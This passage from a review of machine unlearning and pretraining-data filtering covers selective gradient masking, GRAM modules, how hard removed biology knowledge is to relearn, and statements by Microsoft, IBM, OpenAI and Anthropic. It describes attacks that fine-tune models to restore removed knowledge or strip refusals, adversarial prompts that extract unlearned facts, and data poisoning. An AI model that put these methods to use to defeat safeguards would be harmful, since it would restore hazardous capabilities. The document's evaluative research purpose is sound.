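where θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the error L increases, and η for the size of the step. Cloud and colleagues' original version blocked the signal at an earlier point, which disturbed the learning of the remaining weights and still let some of the unwanted knowledge through.

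This should also help with biology text that the classifier missed. Once the reserved weights have become good at biology, the model mainly uses them to predict any biology text, labeled or not, so training on that text mainly changes those weights. Cloud and colleagues called this absorption. Shilov and colleagues checked for it by measuring how strongly different texts changed each group of weights when no updates were blocked. They found that unlabeled text on the unwanted subject mainly changed the reserved weights.

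They measured the benefit with children's stories in English and Spanish, trying to produce a model without Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. They call the ratio of the two numbers leakage:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

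With ordinary filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the largest model in this test, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed at or below 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. Smaller models leaked more. The unlabeled Spanish was chosen at random, but a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which may also be the ones that the reserved weights fail to absorb.

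The sevenfold figure comes from a more realistic test, in which Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Then they fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

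| Model | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The new method took seven times as much training to undo as RMU, and so did strict filtering. The abstract mentions only RMU, so a reader could take the sevenfold figure as an advantage over filtering. The method's advantage over strict filtering was that it preserved more knowledge of neighboring subjects, but it needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Shilov and colleagues also considered whether their model resisted retraining because it was slightly worse overall. They compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early, and the two recovered the knowledge at a similar pace in the later part of the attack.

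Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, two-thirds as many, so the attacker had to repeat much of the original training. This is close to removal in practice, though only for a small model and one way of measuring knowledge.

### GRAM and its removable modules

A hospital's virologists might need knowledge that a developer doesn't want to give everyone. With filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects, such as one with virology and one without it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues propose GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method for training a single model with parts that a developer can remove. They work mainly at the company AE Studio and published the method with Anthropic in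 July 2026.

GRAM adds small modules beside the multilayer perceptron in each layer, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E_core is the ordinary perceptron and Eᵢ is the module for subject i. The switch mᵢ is 1 when the module is in use and 0 when it isn't. On virology text, the model uses the core and the virology module. The module always learns from the text, and the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On ordinary text, the software occasionally switches on a module at random so that the core gets used to its presence. A developer who wants a model without virology deletes that module.

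In the main experiment, a GRAM model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues compared it with five models trained on filtered data, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each. GRAM's results were close to those of all five models, and it used a fifth of their combined computation. Its modules also worked together, so the four can be included or left out in 16 combinations.

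A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in most of these tests. It trains the model on filtered data and then trains a separate set of LoRA weights on each sensitive subject. GRAM was better when several subjects were switched on at once and when labels were missing.

Roland and colleagues scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same error. A score of 1 means the model is as good as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is as good as that model was halfway through training. When they removed the labels from half of all the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, and filtering scored 0.85. This comparison puts filtering at a disadvantage because it treats every unlabeled document as harmless, whereas a developer would run a classifier over all of them. The result applies to a filter that misses half the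 hazardous text.

Roland and colleagues used a much weaker recovery test than *Deep Ignorance* did, fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens for each subject, one six-hundredth as many. GRAM and the filtered models resisted this well, while a model unlearned with a method called MaxEnt recovered most of the knowledge it had lost. Roland and colleagues say their budget represents "a limited adversary" and expect that more data would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

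Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those without virology fell further behind the ordinary model on virology, and fine-tuning closed less of the gap. The second trend is partly a result of the test's design, because the attacker's data stayed the same while the training data grew. They ran the two largest sizes only once each, and GRAM's score on the virology it was meant to keep was anomalous at 5 billion parameters. They caution in their blog post that the scores are relative, and that in absolute terms the bigger models "are still better at the forgotten capabilities". A larger model without the virology module might therefore perform better on virology than a smaller one, though worse than it would have otherwise.

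According to the post, the research is preliminary and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. Nobody has yet shown how to turn a GRAM model into a chatbot, and the extra training this requires might mix the separated knowledge.

### How much harder relearning becomes

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still uses the 10,000-step result as its example of a filtered model that resists an attack, but cautions that models may acquire dangerous abilities through online search. Other groups have run smaller tests of the same idea. All of them found that teaching a filtered model takes more work than restoring an unlearned one, though they disagree about how much more.

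| Study | Model size | Unlearned or suppressed model | Advantage of document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | circuit breaking | more than 10 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | RMU | 6.5 to 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | RMU | 1.5 times |

Rathi and Radford's figure is far below the others. For each model, they chose the learning rate that restored it in the fewest steps, which may have helped the attack against the filtered models in particular. They also removed medicine, which ordinary web pages discuss often, so their document filter probably left a lot of it behind. Their own method supports this explanation, since the model that never saw the marked tokens needed 13 times as much training as RMU.

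This makes the ratio R from the earlier section harder to interpret. R compares the effort needed to attack an unlearned model with the effort needed to teach a model that never learned the subject. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, RMU looks fairly close to removal when the comparison model is document-filtered (R = 0.67) but very far from it when that model is token-filtered (R = 0.08). A developer who reports R therefore needs to say how thoroughly filtering removed the subject from the comparison model's training data.

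### The dispute over what filtering costs

Few dispute that filtering can lower a model's score on hazardous questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it effective against some unwanted capabilities but lists expense, filter errors and harm to data quality as obstacles. Running the filter is the smallest of these, taking under 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance*.

Classification errors are a more serious problem. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents with a precision of 44%. For every 100 hazardous documents in the data, it would remove 98, along with about 125 harmless ones. Because the harmless documents resemble the hazardous ones, they are likely to be biology papers that legitimate researchers would find useful.

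According to one member of the *Deep Ignorance* team, the filtered models kept their scores on MMLU's biology questions, and replacing the removed documents with other biology text made up for most of the damage. But these questions are at school and college level. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of retained knowledge, because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. As a result, nobody measured the loss where it was probably greatest. Other experiments also suggest that closely related subjects lose the most. Chemistry and biology suffered first when Chen and colleagues made their filter stricter, and Shilov and colleagues' strict filter did the most harm to subjects next to biology.

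Some people at AI companies doubt that the loss is worth it. In an online discussion in 2026, one of them said that filtering had not given enough assurance against misuse and would give less as models learn to look things up. The same member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied that such reports leave out details needed to judge them, such as how careful the filter was, whether anything replaced the removed text, and how much related knowledge the model lost. He conceded that it will be hard to remove a subject precisely with simple filters. He also suggested giving most users a filtered model and giving registered scientists a second version trained on the removed data. Rathi and Radford propose something similar, and GRAM is an attempt to make this approach cheaper.

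Others in the discussion argued that filtering is redundant. If a model can find the missing facts online, the developer needs another way to stop it from using them, and that method should also work for facts in the weights. Responding to a similar question about GRAM, Roland and colleagues argued that a model without the knowledge has to read or derive it where the developer can monitor it, and that this takes the user more computation. Both arguments concern models that a company runs itself. They are much weaker for open-weight models, which the developer cannot monitor.

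The hardest part of the dispute is whether small experiments predict what happens in frontier models, and the evidence is mixed. Within the sizes they tried, Rathi and Radford and Roland and colleagues found that filtering had a larger relative effect on larger models, and Shilov and colleagues found that leakage shrank as models grew. But larger models also learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite a study of data poisoning, in which someone plants text to make a model misbehave. The study found that the number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew. Planting a behavior differs from teaching a field, but if the pattern carries over, larger models will need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective with model size up to a point and then less effective, once models can learn a subject from the few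 passages the filter misses.

Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, and one token in a thousand belongs to hazardous text. A filter that catches 98% of that text would remove 14.7 billion tokens and leave 300 million. That is about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in the largest published attack, although the remaining text is probably less explicit than a collection of specialist papers, so the model would learn less from it.

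Good labels may also become harder to get. Rathi and Radford used models far more capable than the ones they trained to label medical text, but a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labeling error made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it removes more harmless text and requires more computation to learn from what remains.

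## What developers and public bodies say

A company that writes about unlearning may be presenting its research, describing a safeguard in its products, or reporting a test by outsiders. Readers can easily confuse these because a company may publish all three on the same website. Most of what Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic have written about making models forget concerns research, while OpenAI's statements about its gpt-oss models concern a product that anyone can download.

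### Microsoft on forgetting, 2023 and 2026

In the post announcing their Harry Potter result in October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich compared unlearning to taking an ingredient out of a baked cake, which "seems nearly impossible", but later referred to the model's "erased knowledge". The post that Hughes published for Microsoft Research on 30 November 2026 has a very different message, with the social media headline "AI models told to forget can still be made to remember".

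Five researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and three at Microsoft wrote the later post, having released a paper on the subject in August. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model about TOFU's invented authors, then used four methods to make it unlearn two of them. Several of the methods scored above 0.91 for forget quality. A second language model then wrote prompts to draw out the forgotten facts and rewrote any that failed.

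The paper explains the press report of recovery "in up to 84.3% of tests". Each test is one response to a hostile prompt, and it counts as a leak if a third model gives it a leakage score above 0.2. The four unlearned models leaked in 72.8% to 84.3% of their responses, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning, so the four methods reduced leakage by only 3 to 15 percentage points. Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks 2.95% of the time.

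The threshold of 0.2 is low, so a response may count as a leak even if it reveals only part of an answer. Gupta and colleagues checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. All 40 questions concern the same two authors, and some of the prompts offered a choice of answers, so a model never trained on text about these authors would still guess some answers correctly. Testing such a model with the same prompts would measure how much of the leakage was guesswork.

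Microsoft's researchers wrote in 2023 about what the model had lost, and in 2026 about what someone could still get out of it. This change in what the company published was not a formal change of position, since the two posts have different authors and both concern experiments on models that Meta had trained. Microsoft Research also listed the critical paper by Bogen and colleagues among its publications in October 2025.

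### Russinovich's new word

Mark Russinovich, of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, co-wrote the Harry Potter paper. In February 2025, he and a colleague proposed "unmemorization", a method with a smaller goal (Russinovich and Salem, 2025, *Obliviate*). It stops a model from reproducing a text word for word but leaves the model's understanding of the text alone. They contrast this with unlearning, in which they expect the model to "completely forget the concept".

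A model that has unmemorized the Harry Potter books should still be able to identify Harry Potter and answer questions about him. Russinovich and Salem give a commercial reason for this narrower goal, saying that copyright agreements between AI companies and publishers seem to focus on exact wording and that companies are limiting how much text a model may repeat. They add that this definition "simplifies the unlearning problem".

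The method goes through the protected text and selects one token after every five. For each selected token, it takes the model's ten most likely predictions, deletes the one that matches the text, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives the book's next word a probability of 80%, "waving" 15% and "staring" 5%. The new targets are 75% for "waving" and 25% for "staring". Training then minimizes

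L = λ_f · L_forget + λ_m · L_maintain

L_forget measures how far the model is from the new targets at the selected tokens, and L_maintain measures how far it has moved from its original predictions everywhere else. The two constants set the balance between these two terms. Once the model departs from the book at one word, its own output leads it further away. The method skips any token that the model predicts with complete certainty, because there is no sensible alternative to promote.

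Russinovich and Salem tested four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on ten articles of about 380 words each, which they had first trained the models to recite. The longest sequence of words that the output shared with an article fell from more than 360 words to 4 or 5. For excerpts from well-known books that the models had memorized in pretraining, it fell to 2 to 5 words. Scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than 1%. They tried prompts that began at different points in each text, and reported the worst result for each text instead of an average.

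These results support a claim of non-expression, which is roughly what the paper claims. Its threat model covers only "non-adversarial settings", and it concedes that a motivated attacker might still extract the text. The method may also do less than copyright law requires. A close paraphrase of a page could share no more than five consecutive words with the original and still be "substantially similar" to it, the legal test that Bogen and colleagues discuss. A contract between a publisher and an AI company could instead limit how many consecutive words the output shares with the original, and the paper's measure would then show directly whether the output met that limit.

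Russinovich and Salem list the Harry Potter method among approximate forms of unlearning, each with its own trade-offs, so the new term is not a retraction. They describe their own approach as lying between complete unlearning and output filtering. They also mention companies' main practices, which remove nothing from the weights: detecting and blocking copyrighted output with filters such as Azure's, and training models not to produce it.

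### IBM's explainer

IBM used the language of removal more freely. In *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*, an article for a general audience, IBM says that unlearning "retroactively removes specific unwanted data or behavior". The undated article must be later than October 2023 because it discusses the Harry Potter model. As a sign of success, it quotes that model's new answer when asked who Harry Potter is, which begins by calling him a British actor, writer and director. This wrong answer doesn't establish that the model has lost the correct information.

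IBM's main result in the article is that a team led by Nathalie Baracaldo, a research scientist at the company, reduced a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8% in 224 seconds. This change in behavior is useful if people mostly want the model to stop writing abuse. It is little evidence of whether unlearning can delete a person's records, which is another use the article proposes.

Baracaldo says in one part of the article that unlearning methods "are still in their infancy and they don't yet scale well", but at the end she praises the ability to patch a model "to remove everything that's unwanted". According to the article, developers also lack reliable ways to measure whether unlearning has worked. The article names no IBM product that uses the technique.

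A shorter IBM notice comes closer to a testable definition. In *Why we’re teaching LLMs to forget things*, dated 9 October 2024, Varshney (2024) wrote that the aim is to remove the influence of unwanted data so that the model "behaves as if it never saw the information". This is a loose version of equivalence. A developer could test it by comparing the model with a retrained reference model, although similar behavior would not show what the weights contain.

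### What OpenAI says about gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models and the tests OpenAI ran on them, states that releasing the weights is risky because attackers can fine-tune them to get around refusals or to make the model more harmful. OpenAI can then neither add safeguards nor "revoke access".

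According to the card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI thus reports using filtering as a safeguard in a released product, which goes further than the experiments by EleutherAI and Anthropic. The company also trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

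OpenAI based its case for the release on whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, rather than on either measure. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for severe risks. In biology, it means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

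### A simulated attacker with a million dollars

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe those tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published alongside the card. They point out that earlier releases mostly came with figures on how often the model refused unsafe requests. Such figures describe the model as released, but an attacker would modify it first.

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. A million dollars, the bottom of that range, is 5,000 times the estimated $200 for the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, it would also buy 500,000 hours, nearly a quarter of the 2.1 million that OpenAI reports for training the larger gpt-oss model. The researchers nevertheless assumed that their attacker couldn't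 build a comparable model from scratch.

The model's refusals were easy to remove. After a further round of training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, it refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. The effect was especially clear on long-form questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts.

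To simulate an attack, Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model as capable in biology as they could. They trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser, because they had found earlier that browsing raised scores on such tests. The training questions included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a benchmark that Li and colleagues had built to measure unlearning.

| Compared with | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology |
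|---|---|
| o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level | one point better on one internal test, worse on the others |
| Leading open-weight models | mostly about equal or slightly better, clearly better on one test of troubleshooting |
| Human experts | better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols |

In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model also did worse than o3. Taking a majority vote among many answers to the same question, which an attacker could also pay for, did not improve the biology scores.

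Like the claims for tamper-resistant safeguards, this claim is bounded, but it concerns the model's capability rather than whether its safeguards survived. OpenAI claims that even with the refusals gone and a well-funded team training the model to be as dangerous as it could, the result did not count as High. Failed attacks are limited evidence here too, since someone may yet find a better method. But OpenAI's researchers used the company's best training methods, which most attackers don't have.

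Part of the card's argument is that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the competing models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overestimated what gpt-oss added. If this comparison were the only test, developers could keep releasing models slightly more capable than the best open one, and each would pass while the total risk grew. The High threshold guards against this because it doesn't depend on what competitors have released.

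### How much the filter contributed

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether having less biology in the training data made a difference. Besides filtering, OpenAI had cut several of gpt-oss's biology-related datasets roughly in half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. The researchers removed o4-mini's refusals and expected it to outperform gpt-oss in biology, but the two scored about the same. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

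That finding may not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies tested different things. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every document on a narrow subject and compared models that otherwise had much the same training. Halving a dataset leaves the other half for the model to learn from, and gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways, so comparing them is weak evidence of how well the reused GPT-4o filters worked. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful interpretation. If having twice as much biology data made no visible difference, an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it.

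SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four further sets of biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. These results are evidence about how capable the attacked model was, but they don't measure how much hazardous text the filter caught. OpenAI also asked outside experts to comment on its fine-tuning method, and the card lists separately the recommendations OpenAI adopted and those it did not.

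### Anthropic's safeguards and its research

In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which announces its GRAM research, Anthropic says it currently safeguards its products by training models to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. It acknowledges that these measures "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model", so a determined attacker may still find a way around them.

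In the terms used earlier, this is openly declared suppression. Anthropic uses the same word for an unlearning method it compared with GRAM, saying the method "only suppressed the knowledge". It presents GRAM as a possible route to stronger control but is not sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model. In the post, Anthropic mentions its earlier filtering experiment but does not say whether it pretrained any Claude model on data filtered that way.

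The study by Shone and Dunlap is not about Anthropic's products either. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports the researchers' view that a method that truly deleted hazardous information might score badly on today's tests. If so, a developer who chose an unlearning method by benchmark results could reject the one that worked.

### Public bodies and the evidence they have

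The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in *Deep Ignorance*. Its website also carries *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, in which Feng, Xu and colleagues question the evidence against unlearning. They argue that some tests give the model so much new information that the tests teach it the forgotten material again. They also find that results vary considerably from task to task.

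The criticism applies most directly to attacks that train on the forget set, and much less to Deeb and Roger's split-facts test or to recovery through rounding. Still, a regulator who reads that testers "recovered" 90% of a model's lost knowledge should ask how much of it the testers supplied. The paper is research, not government policy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence but imposes no duties on developers. OpenAI's High threshold binds only OpenAI, which wrote it and decides whether a model has reached it. The General Data Protection Regulation is law, and people can enforce it against a company that never agreed to it.

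### Assessing misuse and erasing data

A misuse assessment estimates how much a model would add to the chance of serious harm. The assessor has to consider who might attack the model, what they could afford and what they could get elsewhere. If restoring a model's knowledge of some pathogen would cost at least $50,000 and take months of expert work, she could reasonably conclude that this rules out most of the attackers she worries about. She would conclude otherwise if a comparable model with the knowledge intact were available for free. The cost of recovery helps her decide in both cases, even though the knowledge may still be in the weights.

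A request for erasure starts from a person's rights over his data. Suppose a model has memorized a man's home address, and he asks the company to erase it. The company applies an unlearning method, and testers with $10,000 fail to recover the address. Someone assessing the risk of misuse might be satisfied, because hardly anyone would pay that much for one address. But the man asked for the address to be erased, and if a $20,000 attack would succeed, the company still holds it in recoverable form. He shouldn't have to prove that anyone intends to pay for the attack.

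The cost per person may also be much lower than it looks, because one attack can restore many people's data. A $20,000 attack that restores the records of 10,000 people costs $2 a person. The company might pay nothing, since it may have kept a copy of the model from before unlearning. Attacks also tend to get cheaper, so one that seemed too expensive when the company answered the request might not be a few years later.

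A bounded-cost claim can still have legal value. Under Recital 26 of the regulation, part of the preamble that guides its interpretation, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, taking cost and time into account. A company could argue that weights no longer contain personal data if nobody can realistically extract a name or address from them. Recital 26 covers the company's own means as well as those of outsiders, so the company would have to count any copies it had kept. The European court's ruling on Google's search results offers some support for this argument, but it concerned links, and lawyers still disagree about whether the right to erasure applies to trained models at all.

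IBM suggests in its explainer that unlearning "could help ensure" that companies comply with this law. Whether it can depends on how courts settle that disagreement. A company that wants a safer option in the meantime can delete the man's records from its training data, leave them out of the next model and keep evidence that it did so. Thudi and colleagues argue that only the procedure can be audited, which would make this kind of record better evidence than any test of the finished weights. But the man would have to wait for the next model, and the company would still need to suppress his address in the current one.
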